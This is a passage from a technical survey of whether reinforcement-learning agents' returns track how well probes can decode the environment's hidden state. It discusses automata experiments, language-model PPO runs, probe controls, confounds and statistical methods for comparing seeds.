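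Both measures are much worse at 11 states than at 3, but they don't decline steadily in between, and results vary too much between seeds to tell whether 9 states are easier than 7. Allchin separately ran the five-state counter with three seeds and got an average return of 0.50, compared with 0.72 here.

### Failing with and without the state

An agent can earn little reward because it has not learned the state or because it acts badly despite having learned it. Allchin calls the first failure a *perception gap* if a supervised version of the network can represent the state. The second is the planning gap that the theorems allow.

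Allchin's clearest perception gap comes from a task called mined_ean. He built it by using an algorithm to reconstruct the automaton behind a program that checks retail barcode numbers. The automaton has 20 states and 10 symbols. The agent's return was only 0.18 and its probe gap 0.03. The supervised network predicted the state perfectly when trained on 104,000 examples. It did not when trained on a tenth as many, and from that result Allchin could easily have concluded that the network was incapable of the task.

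In ends_with_1000, the agent has to end the sequence with 1000. Its probe gap was 0.62, but its return was 0.41. The state in this task is the part of 1000 that the latest symbols already match, so the network only has to remember the last four symbols. Using that information is harder because the agent has to prepare several steps ahead while random symbols keep interrupting the sequence.

On nine of Allchin's tasks, agents fell at least 0.25 short of the best return, and the probe gaps on those tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. Across all his designed and reconstructed tasks, the Spearman correlation between the shortfall in return and the probe gap was −0.29. A low return is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent has learned the state. The correlation is weak partly because raw probe gaps are compared between tasks with different ceilings, but that can't explain a range as wide as 0.03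 to 0.65.

### A test on 153 new automata

Allchin chose those tasks by hand, so he also generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and two or three symbols. He trained five PPO agents on each and averaged their results. He counted the state as recovered if mean recovery was at least 0.5, and return as high if it was at least 0.85. Allchin's counts give this table:

| | High return | Low return |
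|---|---|---|
| State recovered | 26 | 21 |
| State not recovered | 2 | 104 |

The agents achieved a high return on 26 of the 47 automata whose state they recovered (55%), and on 2 of the 106 whose state they didn't (2%). Treating both measures as yes-or-no variables gives a correlation of 0.64, but this single coefficient doesn't show that recovering the state seems almost necessary for a high return and far from sufficient, as expected from the theorems.

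The table can't rule out a proportional relation, however, because the two thresholds differ. If return always equalled recovery, every automaton between 0.5 and 0.85 would count as having a recovered state and a low return. Lowering the return threshold to 0.80 moves only 6 of the 21 automata out of that cell, so most of them are not close to the return threshold. A task like ends_with_1000 is stronger evidence against proportionality, because the probe recovers the state fully and return is still less than half the optimum.

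Each entry is also an average over five seeds, which can create a planning gap that no individual agent has. Suppose three seeds recover the state fully and earn the best return of 1, while two recover nothing and earn 0.5. Mean recovery is 0.6 and mean return is 0.8, so the automaton counts as having a recovered state and a low return, even though return matches recovery in every run. Averaging can also hide exceptions. If one seed earned a high return with no trace of the state, the other four would probably keep the automaton in the top row. The count of 2 therefore doesn't limit how many individual runs could be exceptions.

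When an agent earns a high return but a probe can't recover the state, the probe may also have tested for more than the task requires. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs (2022)* describes an agent that solved a task with three possible hidden states at each step. At two of the steps, its learned decoder could not clearly separate the two good states, because both required the same action. Allchin tested for this by merging states that always have the same value and the same best actions, then rescoring the probes. None of the 153 automata switched between recovered and not recovered. The merging was cautious, so some unnecessary distinctions may have remained.

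### Why counting is hard to learn from reward

Whether an automaton is a *permutation automaton*, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same state, predicts most of the failures. Parity is an example, since 0 leaves both states unchanged and 1 swaps them. If two histories lead to different states, they still lead to different states after the same symbols are added to both, so the agent has to keep counting. By contrast, in the two-state counter that depends on the last digit, every new symbol makes all earlier ones irrelevant.

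Agents failed to recover the state in 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the other 50. Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata. The kind he expected to be hardest make up only about 1% of suitable random automata, so the overall failure rate is much higher than it would be in a random sample.

His explanation is that random symbols hide how early actions affect the reward. Suppose a parity agent chooses a 1, the environment later draws a random symbol, and the agent's later choices don't respond to what it has seen. The count is then equally likely to be even or odd whichever symbol the agent chose, so the final reward carries no information about that action. The action can affect the average reward only if the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps to go, the probability of this is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

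Allchin extends this to other permutation automata in three steps:

1. The learning signal for an action is at most proportional to the difference it makes to the chance of winning.
2. Each symbol the agent chooses only rearranges the chances attached to the states, or mixes such rearrangements, so it can't increase the overall differences between them. A random symbol averages over all the rearrangements and shrinks those differences by a factor σ or more.
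3. Averaging over which of the s later steps are random gives a limit of B√N × (c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ on the learning signal, where N is the number of states and B limits how strongly one action can move the network's weights.

σ is 0 for parity and about 0.81 for the five-state counter. With c = 0.5, the counter's limit therefore shrinks by about 10% with each additional step.

The argument assumes that the agent's later choices don't depend on what it has seen, which is true at the start of training. It need not apply to an agent that responds to what it has seen. For instance, a parity agent could restore an even count whenever it has control, and would then need to count only the 1s since its last turn. But an agent has little reason to start doing this. If its memory vector is the same for even and odd counts, choosing 0 at the last step wins as often as choosing 1, so the agent gets no learning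 signal even from the action that decides the outcome.

Allchin presents this as a candidate explanation, and it has exceptions. Agents learned the mod 3 counter, a permutation automaton. They also learned a permutation automaton with a "hold" symbol, which let them stop in an accepting state whenever they had control. Adding a hold to the five-state counter raised return from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe gap from 0.17 to 0.27. The explanation also doesn't cover most of the 20 failures among the other automata, where early actions continued to affect the outcome.

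In the 104 automata with neither a recovered state nor a high return, the two failures may have a common cause that prevents the agent from learning both to count and to act on the count. The association also holds among permutation automata alone, so it isn't simply a difference between hard and easy kinds of automata. Allchin describes the two automata with a high return but no recovered state as non-permutation cases, so among permutation automata, agents achieved a high return in 9 of the 17 tasks with a recovered state and none of the 86 without.

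### When return collapses and the state remains

Allchin's most detailed results for individual seeds come from a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. He described each step of the seven-state counter to the model in words, replaced the symbols with arbitrary ones, and trained the model with PPO. The model had to answer without writing reasoning, so it couldn't keep the count in its text. Episodes had eight symbols, and the model controlled 80% of them on average.

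He also calculated how well an agent could do if it remembered only the latest symbols. Random play gets 0.18 of the best return, an agent that remembers one symbol can get up to 0.71, and one that remembers four can get 0.96. With short sequences, therefore, little of the reward depends on the full count.

All six seeds plateaued for part of training at a return between 0.47 and 0.68. Five then climbed to peaks of 0.95 or above (one estimate exceeded 1 through sampling noise), but four of these later fell below random play and the fifth returned to the plateau. Allchin probed the activations from which the model chooses its next symbol, using saved copies from three of the six runs. Probe accuracy gives each state equal weight, and chance is between 0.14 and 0.20.

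| Run | Training iteration | Return | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 135 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| A | 225 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| B | 105 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| B | 240 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| B | 285 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| B | 300 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| C | before training | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| C | 135 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 195 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| C | 210 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| C | 225 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| C | 300 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Across the eleven trained copies, the Pearson correlation between return and probe accuracy is only 0.08. In run A, probe accuracy was twice as high after return had fallen to 0.06 as it had been during the plateau. In run C, probe accuracy dropped from 1.00 to 0.46 within 15 iterations, while return fell only from 0.96 to 0.86. The model could already track much of a short sequence before training, so a high probe score was possible at every stage and is weak evidence of what the model learned from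 reward.

In run B, the model may have left a decodable state unused because some of the information did not reach the point where it chooses. After the collapse, a linear probe had an accuracy of 0.81 at the last symbol of the record but 0.54 at the point of choice. The probe's accuracy may also have been raised by the model's behaviour, since a collapsed model that repeats the same choices produces few different sequences, which makes the state easier to predict. Both explanations are tentative because there are only two collapsed copies.

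*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training (2026)* found a similar separation in another language model. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, the model became worse at recalling values, while a probe's accuracy showed no trend. That result also comes from a single run.

Other collapses appear to destroy the representation. *No Representation, No Trust (2024)* followed PPO agents on video games and simulated robots and measured the rank of their activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Performance eventually collapsed in three of six games and three of four robot tasks, and in some cases the rank collapsed at the same time. An agent whose rank had collapsed gave the same action probabilities in every situation. If the activations no longer vary with the situation, a probe can't decode anything about it from them, so these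 runs would probably have both low return and low decodability. Unlike these agents, Allchin's language model began with extensive pretraining.

### Comparing seeds of one recipe

To compare successful and failed runs with everything else equal, we would need many seeds of one recipe on one task, some successful and some not, with a probe result for each. Allchin's three language-model runs fit this design, but three are too few. Several larger studies meet some of these requirements.

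In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained 20 seeds of a recurrent agent to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid. The agent could see only the part of the grid in front of it. A linear probe that predicted the current time step from the agent's memory vector explained 52% of the variance before training and 84% after, and the score rose in 19 of the 20 runs. But every run learned the task, with an average success rate of 95% on new maps, so there were no failed runs to compare. Reveron-Fonseca also did not relate the probe scores to the small differences in success between runs.

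The experiment shows how easily a researcher could probe for the wrong thing, such as a memory of where the agent had seen the ball. A network of similar size with no memory came within 3.3 percentage points of the recurrent agent once it received the time step as an input. Episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time, so knowing the time was useful in itself. A probe for the ball's position might therefore have found little in the best agents.

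Other studies with many seeds also lack failed runs or probe scores for individual runs. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* trained twelve networks on each of two reward-prediction tasks. Linear decoding explained 61% and 67% of the variance in the beliefs, with standard errors of 1 and 2 points, so the networks were very similar. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 language models and added five existing ones, for ten seeds at each of five sizes. Only two runs were outliers in performance, and the published probe scores are averages over seeds. *Sliding Puzzles Gym (2024)* reports a correlation of −0.81 between probe accuracy and the number of steps an agent needs to learn a puzzle, but it compares different algorithms and numbers of training images.

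Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, studied failed runs but did not probe the agents for state. They trained agents from camera images on five simulated movement tasks, using the same recipe with 40 seeds per task. On a walking task, most seeds behaved similarly, but a few never learned. To test whether poor visual features were responsible, they started new runs with the image-processing layers of a successful agent. The large differences between seeds remained. In the failed walking runs they examined, the actions had got stuck at their extreme values, where the learning signal almost vanishes. An agent that fails for this reason might well encode the state, so probing it could reveal a planning gap.

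The full comparison needs far more than the usual five seeds. With five runs, a Pearson correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. With ten runs the threshold is 0.63, and with twenty it is 0.44. Measurement noise also weakens the observed correlation. When Reveron-Fonseca evaluated the same trained agents twice, the two sets of success rates correlated at 0.81. If the probe scores were equally noisy, a true correlation of 0.6 between success and decodability would appear as about 0.49.

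Sorting runs into successes and failures can make evaluation noise worse. Reveron-Fonseca used a threshold to classify each of 30 runs by whether the agent had learned the task. Rerunning the saved agents with new random numbers changed the classification of eight runs. Evaluation noise accounted for about 76% of the variation in the classifications.

Averages are misleading when runs fall into separate groups. *Teach it to stop, not just to click (2026)* reports a task on which about 40% of runs scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. This split became visible only with the tenth seed. For results like these, *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences (2026)* gives the proportion of seeds that succeed instead of a mean and a spread.

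Ordinary variation between seeds can be large enough for this comparison, even without runs that fail completely. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL (2026)* trained agents with the same recipe to reach goals on an 8×8 grid, and their success rates ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67. A state probe on each agent would have directly tested whether state is easier to decode from the more successful ones.

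Allchin's data may already be sufficient for a comparison of runs on the same task. He has released the outputs of his 765 runs, five seeds for each of 153 automata. Subtracting each automaton's average return and recovery from those of its five runs would remove the differences between tasks. Pooling the resulting values would show whether, on the same task and with the same recipe, agents that earn more also encode more of the state.

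## Which shared causes could produce the correlation?

Return and decodability can rise together even if agents do not need the state that the probe decodes, because training time, the states an agent visits, the width of its network or the quality of its optimiser may raise both.

A shared cause can raise both probe accuracy and return without making the correlation misleading. Suppose a better optimiser gives an agent a better memory of the treasure's side, and the agent finds the treasure more often as a result. The optimiser has raised return by improving the representation, as the graded regulator claim predicts. The optimiser is a *confound* if it raises the two measurements separately, for example by making the sign easier to decode and, independently, by teaching the agent not to bump into walls.

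Holding the shared cause fixed helps to tell these cases apart. If the same optimiser trains every agent, and it affects earnings and probe scores separately, agents that earn more will no longer have higher probe scores. If the optimiser raises earnings by improving the representation, the correlation should remain as long as the agents still differ in how well they represent the state. If they don't differ, the correlation can't be measured, and researchers have to change the representation directly.

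### Two curves that both rise

Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, even if they have no connection. Suppose an agent has returns of 10, 30, 35, 55 and 60 at five checkpoints, and probe accuracies of 40%, 48%, 56%, 60% and 64%. The Pearson correlation is 0.97. From one checkpoint to the next, return rises by 20, 5, 20 and 5, and probe accuracy by 8, 8, 4 and 4 points. Probe accuracy rises by 6 points on average whether return rises by 20 or by 5, so the correlation between the changes is 0, and the 0.97 comes entirely from the shared upward trend.

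A correlation of 0 between changes doesn't show that the two quantities are unrelated. An agent might learn to track the state at one checkpoint and learn to use it at the next, in which case the gains would never coincide. Noise also affects changes more than levels. An error of 3 points is small next to a total rise of 24 points, but it is half of a typical 6-point step.

Another check is to correlate the return curve of one run with the probe scores of a different run of the same recipe. Neither run can influence the other, so any correlation comes from the way runs of that recipe generally change over training. Correlations within runs are evidence of a closer link only to the extent that they exceed this one. The check needs several seeds but no extra training.

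### Where the agent goes

In the T-Maze, mutual information has a lower ceiling for agents that visit fewer states. The ceiling is 3 bits for an agent that visits eight states equally often, and 6.67 bits for one that covers the whole corridor of length 50. If two such agents both remembered everything perfectly, the one that crosses the corridor would still have more than twice the information and a much higher return. Dividing each measurement by its ceiling would give both agents a score of 1. Lambrechts and colleagues calculated the ceiling only for optimal policies, so readers cannot correct the earlier checkpoints this way.

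The measurement was also repeated on histories from other policies. A share ε of the actions came from the exploration policy and the rest from the trained agent, with ε running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At ε = 1 the agent chooses none of the actions, so every checkpoint receives the same mix of histories and has the same ceiling on the information. The information still rose during training. These random histories did not stay near the start of the maze. Half of the exploratory moves go right and a sixth go left, which gives an average drift of a third of a cell per step, so an episode of 150 steps is about long enough to reach the end of a 50-cell corridor.

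The states an agent visits therefore can't explain the whole rise, but they may explain part of it. Lambrechts and colleagues ran this check only on the GRU and report no correlation coefficients for it, so it is unclear how much of the 0.82 correlation in the short corridor would remain. They also found less information when more of the actions were random, possibly because an agent that always walks right can work out its position by counting steps, whereas one on a random walk has to keep track of its own moves.

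Recovery also depends on which states the agent visits, even though it corrects for the most common state. For example, a memory might distinguish states 0 and 1 of a five-state counter but confuse the other three. If the agent spends 45% of its time in each of the first two states and divides the rest equally, a probe can be right 93% of the time, a recovery of 0.88. On sequences that visit all five states equally, a probe of the same memory can reach only 60% accuracy, a recovery of 0.50. An agent that learns to steer towards a few states can therefore raise its recovery without remembering anything more.

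Allchin tested for this by probing the agents from his 153 random automata again on sequences from random play. The number of automata whose state the probe failed to recover rose from 106 to 112, with ten new failures and four new successes. The association with permutation automata became slightly stronger, as they made up 93 of the 112 failures, compared with 86 of the 106 before. But on the five-state counter, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The agents had already visited at least 93% of the states on average under their own policies, so the difference came mostly from how often they visited each state.

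Allchin's yes-or-no classification is therefore fairly robust, but a recovery score can change by almost half with the choice of episodes. This matters for the graded regulator claim, which concerns degrees. Random play isn't necessarily the better choice, because a network may track the state well on the sequences it meets in practice and badly on others, and the claim doesn't require an agent to represent situations that never arise.

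A fixed probing dataset makes agents comparable. The experimenter records one set of histories, runs every network over them, and fits a new probe to each network's activations. A new probe is needed each time because training can change the form in which a network stores the same information. The histories can come from random play, a reference agent, or a mixture of all the agents being compared, which ensures that some of the behaviour is familiar to each network. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of drones whose control system is temporarily overridden, scores the memory vector after an interruption with two probes, one fitted to uninterrupted flights and one fitted to interrupted flights. If only the first probe does badly, the memory vector still holds the information in another form.

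Fixed histories can't be used when the probe's target is the agent's own future, as in Sokoban, because the correct answers change as the agent changes. Bush and colleagues therefore trained and tested each checkpoint's probes on that checkpoint's own games.

Probing only successful episodes is the worst choice. *ALER* (2026) describes agents in a variant of the T-Maze where a sign indicates the required turn, but rules can change what the sign means. A probe of the agents' recurrent activations decoded the required turn with an accuracy of 0.70 on all episodes and 0.87 on successful ones. The activations may have carried better information in successful episodes, but selection alone can have the same effect. Suppose an agent chooses a turn at random at the start, stores that choice, and follows it. In its successful episodes, the stored choice always matches the required turn, so a probe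 would decode the required turn with 100% accuracy even though the agent never used the sign.

The places an agent visits also affect what it learns, and a fixed dataset doesn't remove this influence. An agent that reaches the crossroads more often gets more practice with the far end of the corridor, so its network may represent that part of the maze better. Competence would then improve the representation, rather than the other way round, and produce the same correlation.

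### What a probe can read without learned memory

A probe can succeed even though the agent remembers nothing, if the current observation shows the state. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find an invisible path across a grid. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember which tiles were safe. Their probe predicted whether a neighbouring tile that the agent had already tested was on the path. Its score is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe of the current observation alone scored 0.58, because the display marks the tiles the agent has tested.

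The observation-only baseline can change as an agent improves. If a better agent spends more of its time where the observation reveals the state, its on-policy probe score will rise along with its return. Experimenters therefore need to refit the observation-only probe for every agent and checkpoint.

Probes can also find task information in untrained networks. Malegaonkar and colleagues used a second task, similar to the T-Maze, in which an object near the start tells the agent which way to turn at a distant junction. A probe of recurrent networks with random weights identified the object with an AUC of between 0.94 and 1.00. Random connections mix each input into the memory vector, where traces of it can survive for many steps, and a probe with enough examples can find them. After training, the AUC was 0.93 for a GRU and 0.88 for an LSTM, from two seeds each. In all ten runs of both kinds,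 success stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The trained networks still held the information they needed but had not learned to use it.

A high probe score before training can't create a correlation across seeds, because it is much the same for every seed. It can create one when it differs between the things being compared. Tasks with short delays are easier to solve, and their states are easier to decode from an untrained network, so return and decodability will correlate across delays even if training adds nothing to the memory. In Allchin's language models, a probe of the 3-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning identified the state of the five-state counter with a balanced accuracy of 0.61 after eight symbols but only 0.29 after 24, where chance is 0.20.

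A probe trained on the raw history measures how much a probe can compute without the agent's network. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) applied this baseline to networks that predict the next move in the board game Othello. These networks don't choose moves to win, but the same difficulty applies. A linear probe predicted whether each square was empty and, if not, whose piece it held. The probe's score is equivalent to recovery. Under the standard rules, the score was 0.79 from the list of past moves and 0.98 from the trained network. In a variant where pieces never change colour, every probe scored 1.00, whether it was applied to the moves, a trained network or an untrained one.

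In a second environment, two discs move across a field of view. With a small neural network as the probe, trained and untrained networks scored within 0.03 of each other in every version except the one where discs vanish for up to twelve frames and a network has to retain their positions. This suggests choosing a target that the agent can't observe and that a random network soon loses, so that the probe score has to come mostly from memory the agent has learned.

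The untrained baseline has to match the trained network in architecture, width and initial weights. If nobody saved the initial weights, a deterministic training script can recreate them, as *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations* (2026) did by rerunning its initialisation procedure.

### Wider activations and stronger probes

A wider network can raise the probe score without holding more information. Suppose a memory vector has two units, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and a linear probe has to predict whether exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of a and b separates the cases. A third unit, c, that is 1 only when both a and b are 1 adds no information, but it lets the probe compute the answer as a + b − 2c. A wide layer, even a random one, is more likely than a narrow one to contain a useful unit like c. If wider networks also achieve higher return for some other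 reason, return and probe accuracy will correlate across network sizes.

Width can also lower probe accuracy, because a probe on a wider network has more weights and may overfit when examples are few. A linear probe for five states needs about 10,000 weights on 2,048 units but only 160 on 32 units. Comparisons across sizes therefore need plenty of probing data and an untrained network of each width. Width is not a concern in Lambrechts and colleagues' comparison of recurrent cells, since all of their networks had two recurrent layers of 32 units.

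A flexible probe may learn the task rather than read an answer the network has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so the probe can only memorise them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

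A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network could have achieved much of its score by recognising individual words.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between two sets of activations, which is the kind of comparison that a correlation with return relies on. These are the linear probe's results for two layers of ELMo and for an untrained network:

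| Activations | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on the second, which barely beat probes on an untrained network. However, the second layer's probes are clearly the most selective of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's probes gain accuracy because individual words are easier to identify from that layer.

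For agents, the time step can play the role of the word. A competent agent in the T-Maze walks straight to the crossroads, so its position equals the number of steps it has taken. An erratic agent's position is much harder to predict from the time step. A probe for position will therefore improve as the agent improves, even if the network encodes only the time step.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for a similar problem. It probes a language model's activations at successive points in a chain of reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into another run will lead to the right answer. Copying works more often for earlier points, so a probe could do well just by detecting which point an activation came from. One control gives all activations from the same point a single random label, to measure how well the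 probe can identify the point. The other shuffles the true labels among activations from the same point, which preserves only the effect of position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another.

In the T-Maze, the shuffling control would distinguish memory of position from memory of the sign. A perfect agent is always in the same position at step 20, so shuffling records from that step changes nothing and the selectivity for position is zero. The sign at that step differs between episodes, so shuffling breaks its match with the memory, and a probe for the sign would keep its full advantage over the control.

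Low selectivity on a control task can come from the network as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one kind of probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random word labels, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper's explanation is that the activations may help with the control task, because a network that represents each word distinctly makes any labelling of words easier to learn. If training makes an agent's memory vectors more distinct from one another, selectivity may therefore fall while the representation of the state improves.

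When Allchin replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, 103 of the 106 automata stayed on the list of failures and none joined it. So the state being stored in a form that a linear probe can't read doesn't fully explain the agents' failures there.

### Pooling architectures and tasks

A pooled correlation can be high even if there is no relation within any group. For example, two types of network could have the same standard deviations in return and in information, with no correlation between the two measures within either type. If the second type averages four standard deviations higher on both measures, pooling the types gives a correlation of 0.8. That correlation mainly reflects the second type's higher averages.

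Lambrechts and colleagues' separate figures for their five types of recurrent cell allow a comparison with the pooled coefficients:

| Environment | Pooled Spearman | Lowest cell | Highest cell | Average of the five cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| T-Maze, length 50, with slips | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
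| Mountain Hike | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

Pooling the types raises the coefficient most on Varying Mountain Hike, because the LSTM and BRC had both lower returns and much less information there than the other three types. Within types, the coefficient was 0.69 for the LSTM but between 0.23 and 0.44 for the other four. On ordinary Mountain Hike, pooling slightly lowered the coefficient.

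By contrast, the average Pearson coefficient within cells is higher than the pooled one in all three T-Mazes, by between 0.04 and 0.09. In the short corridor, for example, it is 0.86 against 0.82. Differences between architectures therefore can't be the main source of the correlation in the T-Mazes. They probably account for a substantial part of it on Varying Mountain Hike, where the Pearson coefficient also falls within cells, from 0.60 to an average of 0.45.

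A lower correlation within each cell type doesn't prove that the pooled one was spurious, because each type covers a narrower range. A cell that learns quickly has most of its checkpoints near its final return, where the remaining variation is largely noise. This may be why the LSTM, which struggled on Varying Mountain Hike, has the highest coefficient there. The differences between architectures may also be evidence for the graded regulator claim, if some cells get higher returns because they remember more.

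Pooling across tasks is harder to defend. Before fitting any probes, Malegaonkar and colleagues predicted that probe scores would correlate with success. They later judged the correlation they found untrustworthy because it came from differences between their environments. Success and probe scores were both lower on the invisible path than at the junction, partly because of task difficulty and how long a random network retains the information.

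In the path task, Malegaonkar and colleagues gave some agents an exploration bonus, a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar observations. For one architecture, the bonus raised success from 0.17 to 0.62, but the probe's AUC rose by only 0.016. For the GRU and LSTM, success rose slightly and the AUC fell by 0.03 and 0.05. They probed only two seeds per condition, so the small changes in AUC are uncertain. Still, a 0.45 gain in success with almost no gain in decodability is hard to reconcile with a general link between the two.

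### The optimiser and luck

Optimiser quality is the hardest shared cause to classify. Across Allchin's four combinations of optimiser and credit on the mod 3 task, average return and average probe gap have a Pearson correlation of 0.99. All four used the same task and network, so differences between tasks or widths can't explain the correlation. But with only four points, the coefficient mainly shows that the same combinations ranked best and worst on both measures.

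A better optimiser could produce the correlation by improving the representation. An agent that controls the last step of the mod 3 task needs the current remainder to choose the right symbol, so learning to track it should increase return. The optimiser could also improve the part of the network that turns the memory vector into actions. On ends_with_1000, PPO produced a readable state but a poor return, so learning the state and learning to act on it can succeed or fail separately. Researchers could measure how much each contributes by comparing seeds within each combination, or by giving every agent the same representation and training only the part that chooses actions.

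Luck in exploration can have the same effect as a better optimiser, even when every run uses the same training setup. Without the exploration bonus, ten seeds of one architecture tested by Malegaonkar and colleagues had success rates at the junction ranging from 0.52 to 0.99. They suggest that lucky early episodes caused the spread. A run that finds reward early gets a useful training signal sooner, which can improve both its memory and its choice of actions. Comparing seeds therefore controls for size, algorithm and training time, but not for early luck.

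Exploration can also fail completely. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a small penalty for each step off the invisible path, none of their architectures succeeded without the bonus, although the penalty didn't change the best possible policy. The agents avoided the penalty by no longer searching for the path. If some runs keep exploring and others stop, return and decodability could correlate strongly just because the agents that stopped had no chance to learn. Recording how often each run received a reward early in training would let researchers compare runs with similar luck.

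### Separating the sources of variation

When a study has several runs with several checkpoints each, subtracting averages can remove some of these shared causes. The four invented runs in the opening section, two with a small network and two with a large one, gave eight points with a pooled correlation of 0.94 between return and recovery. Subtracting the average of all four runs at each checkpoint removes their shared trend, and the correlation falls to −0.45. Subtracting the average for each network size at each checkpoint also removes the effect of size, and the correlation becomes −1. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on which variation the researcher keeps.

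Three correlations are worth reporting separately:

- The correlation between the runs' averages shows whether runs with higher returns also have higher probe scores.
- The correlation within runs, after subtracting each run's own average, shows whether the two measures rise together, but it still includes the shared effect of training time.
- The correlation after subtracting both the run's average and the checkpoint's average shows whether a run that is unusually good for its stage of training, by its own standards, also has an unusually high probe score.

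Some shared causes vary continuously, and a partial correlation can adjust for them. If return and decodability have a correlation r, and their correlations with the shared cause are u and v, the partial correlation is

(r − uv) / √((1 − u²)(1 − v²)).

For example, if r = 0.8, u = 0.8 and v = 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.31. The formula assumes linear relationships and an accurate measure of the shared cause. The number of weights in a network is only a rough measure of its capacity, so adjusting for it may not remove the full effect of capacity.

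Adjustment can also remove too much. If training time improves return only by improving the representation, subtracting the time trend discards most of the variation that supports the graded regulator claim. Losing the correlation after adjustment therefore doesn't refute the claim, though a correlation that remains is stronger evidence than the unadjusted one.

Repeated checkpoints also make a correlation look more certain than it is. Lambrechts and colleagues trained 20 networks in each environment, four per cell type. If each had 100 checkpoints and a researcher treated all 2,000 points as independent, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.63. But neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are nearly identical. In the extreme case where each run counts as only one observation, the interval would be 0.21 to 0.82.

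Resampling by run, a form of the bootstrap, avoids having to guess how much each checkpoint is worth:

1. Draw as many runs as there are in the study, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the checkpoints of each run drawn, and calculate the correlation.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

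A study that compares architectures should resample runs within each one, so that every sample keeps the original balance between them. Malegaonkar and colleagues resampled whole seeds in this way for their success rates, with ten seeds in each condition. Four runs per type of cell are too few for the method to work well, because drawing four runs from four with replacement gives only 35 distinct samples. Much of the spread from 0.23 to 0.69 between cells on Varying Mountain Hike could therefore be due to chance.

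## If the representation is fixed first, does it predict how well a policy will do?

Most of the agents compared so far learned to represent their environment and to act in it at the same time, so success at the task may have improved their representations. Researchers can rule this out by fixing the representation first. They train a network on other data, freeze its weights and probe it, and only then train a policy that takes the network's activations as input, so nothing the policy learns can affect the probe score. They can also probe every network on the same images and give every policy the same training, which removes differences in the states visited and in training time.

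The graded regulator claim also leads to a clear prediction when the network is frozen. A policy can't distinguish states that produce the same frozen activations, so networks that encode less of the relevant state should support worse policies, unless all of them already encode enough.

The main remaining confound is the general quality of the pretraining. The networks still differ in size, architecture and pretraining data. If a network's activations are well organised, both the state and the right action may be easier to learn from them. Decodability and success would then rise together even if the policies didn't use the variables that the probe decodes.

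### Ranking image encoders before training a policy

The first studies of this kind looked for probes that could predict how well a policy would do, because training a policy on every candidate network is slow. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, pretrained networks on recorded play of Atari video games without showing them the rewards. They then fitted one linear probe to predict whether a reward occurs in the current state and another to predict which action an expert agent would take. Across pretraining methods, the reward probe's score had a significant rank correlation (p < 0.001) with the score that reinforcement learning later reached on nine games, and took up to 600 times less computation to obtain. The two probes sometimes ranked networks differently, and in one comparison of five networks, the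 one with the second-highest reward score had the lowest action score.

Zhang and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had probed for environment state without showing that the results were related to performance. Their own probes don't settle whether they are related, because they predict reward and expert action, which describe the task rather than the environment.

Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) tested state directly in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, comparing nine encoders (networks that turn an image into activations). A small ResNet and a larger vision transformer had learned to classify photographs, and CLIP had learned to match images with captions. MoCo v3, MAE, DINO and DINOv2 had learned from unlabelled images, and R3M from first-person video. The ninth was the image generator Stable Diffusion.

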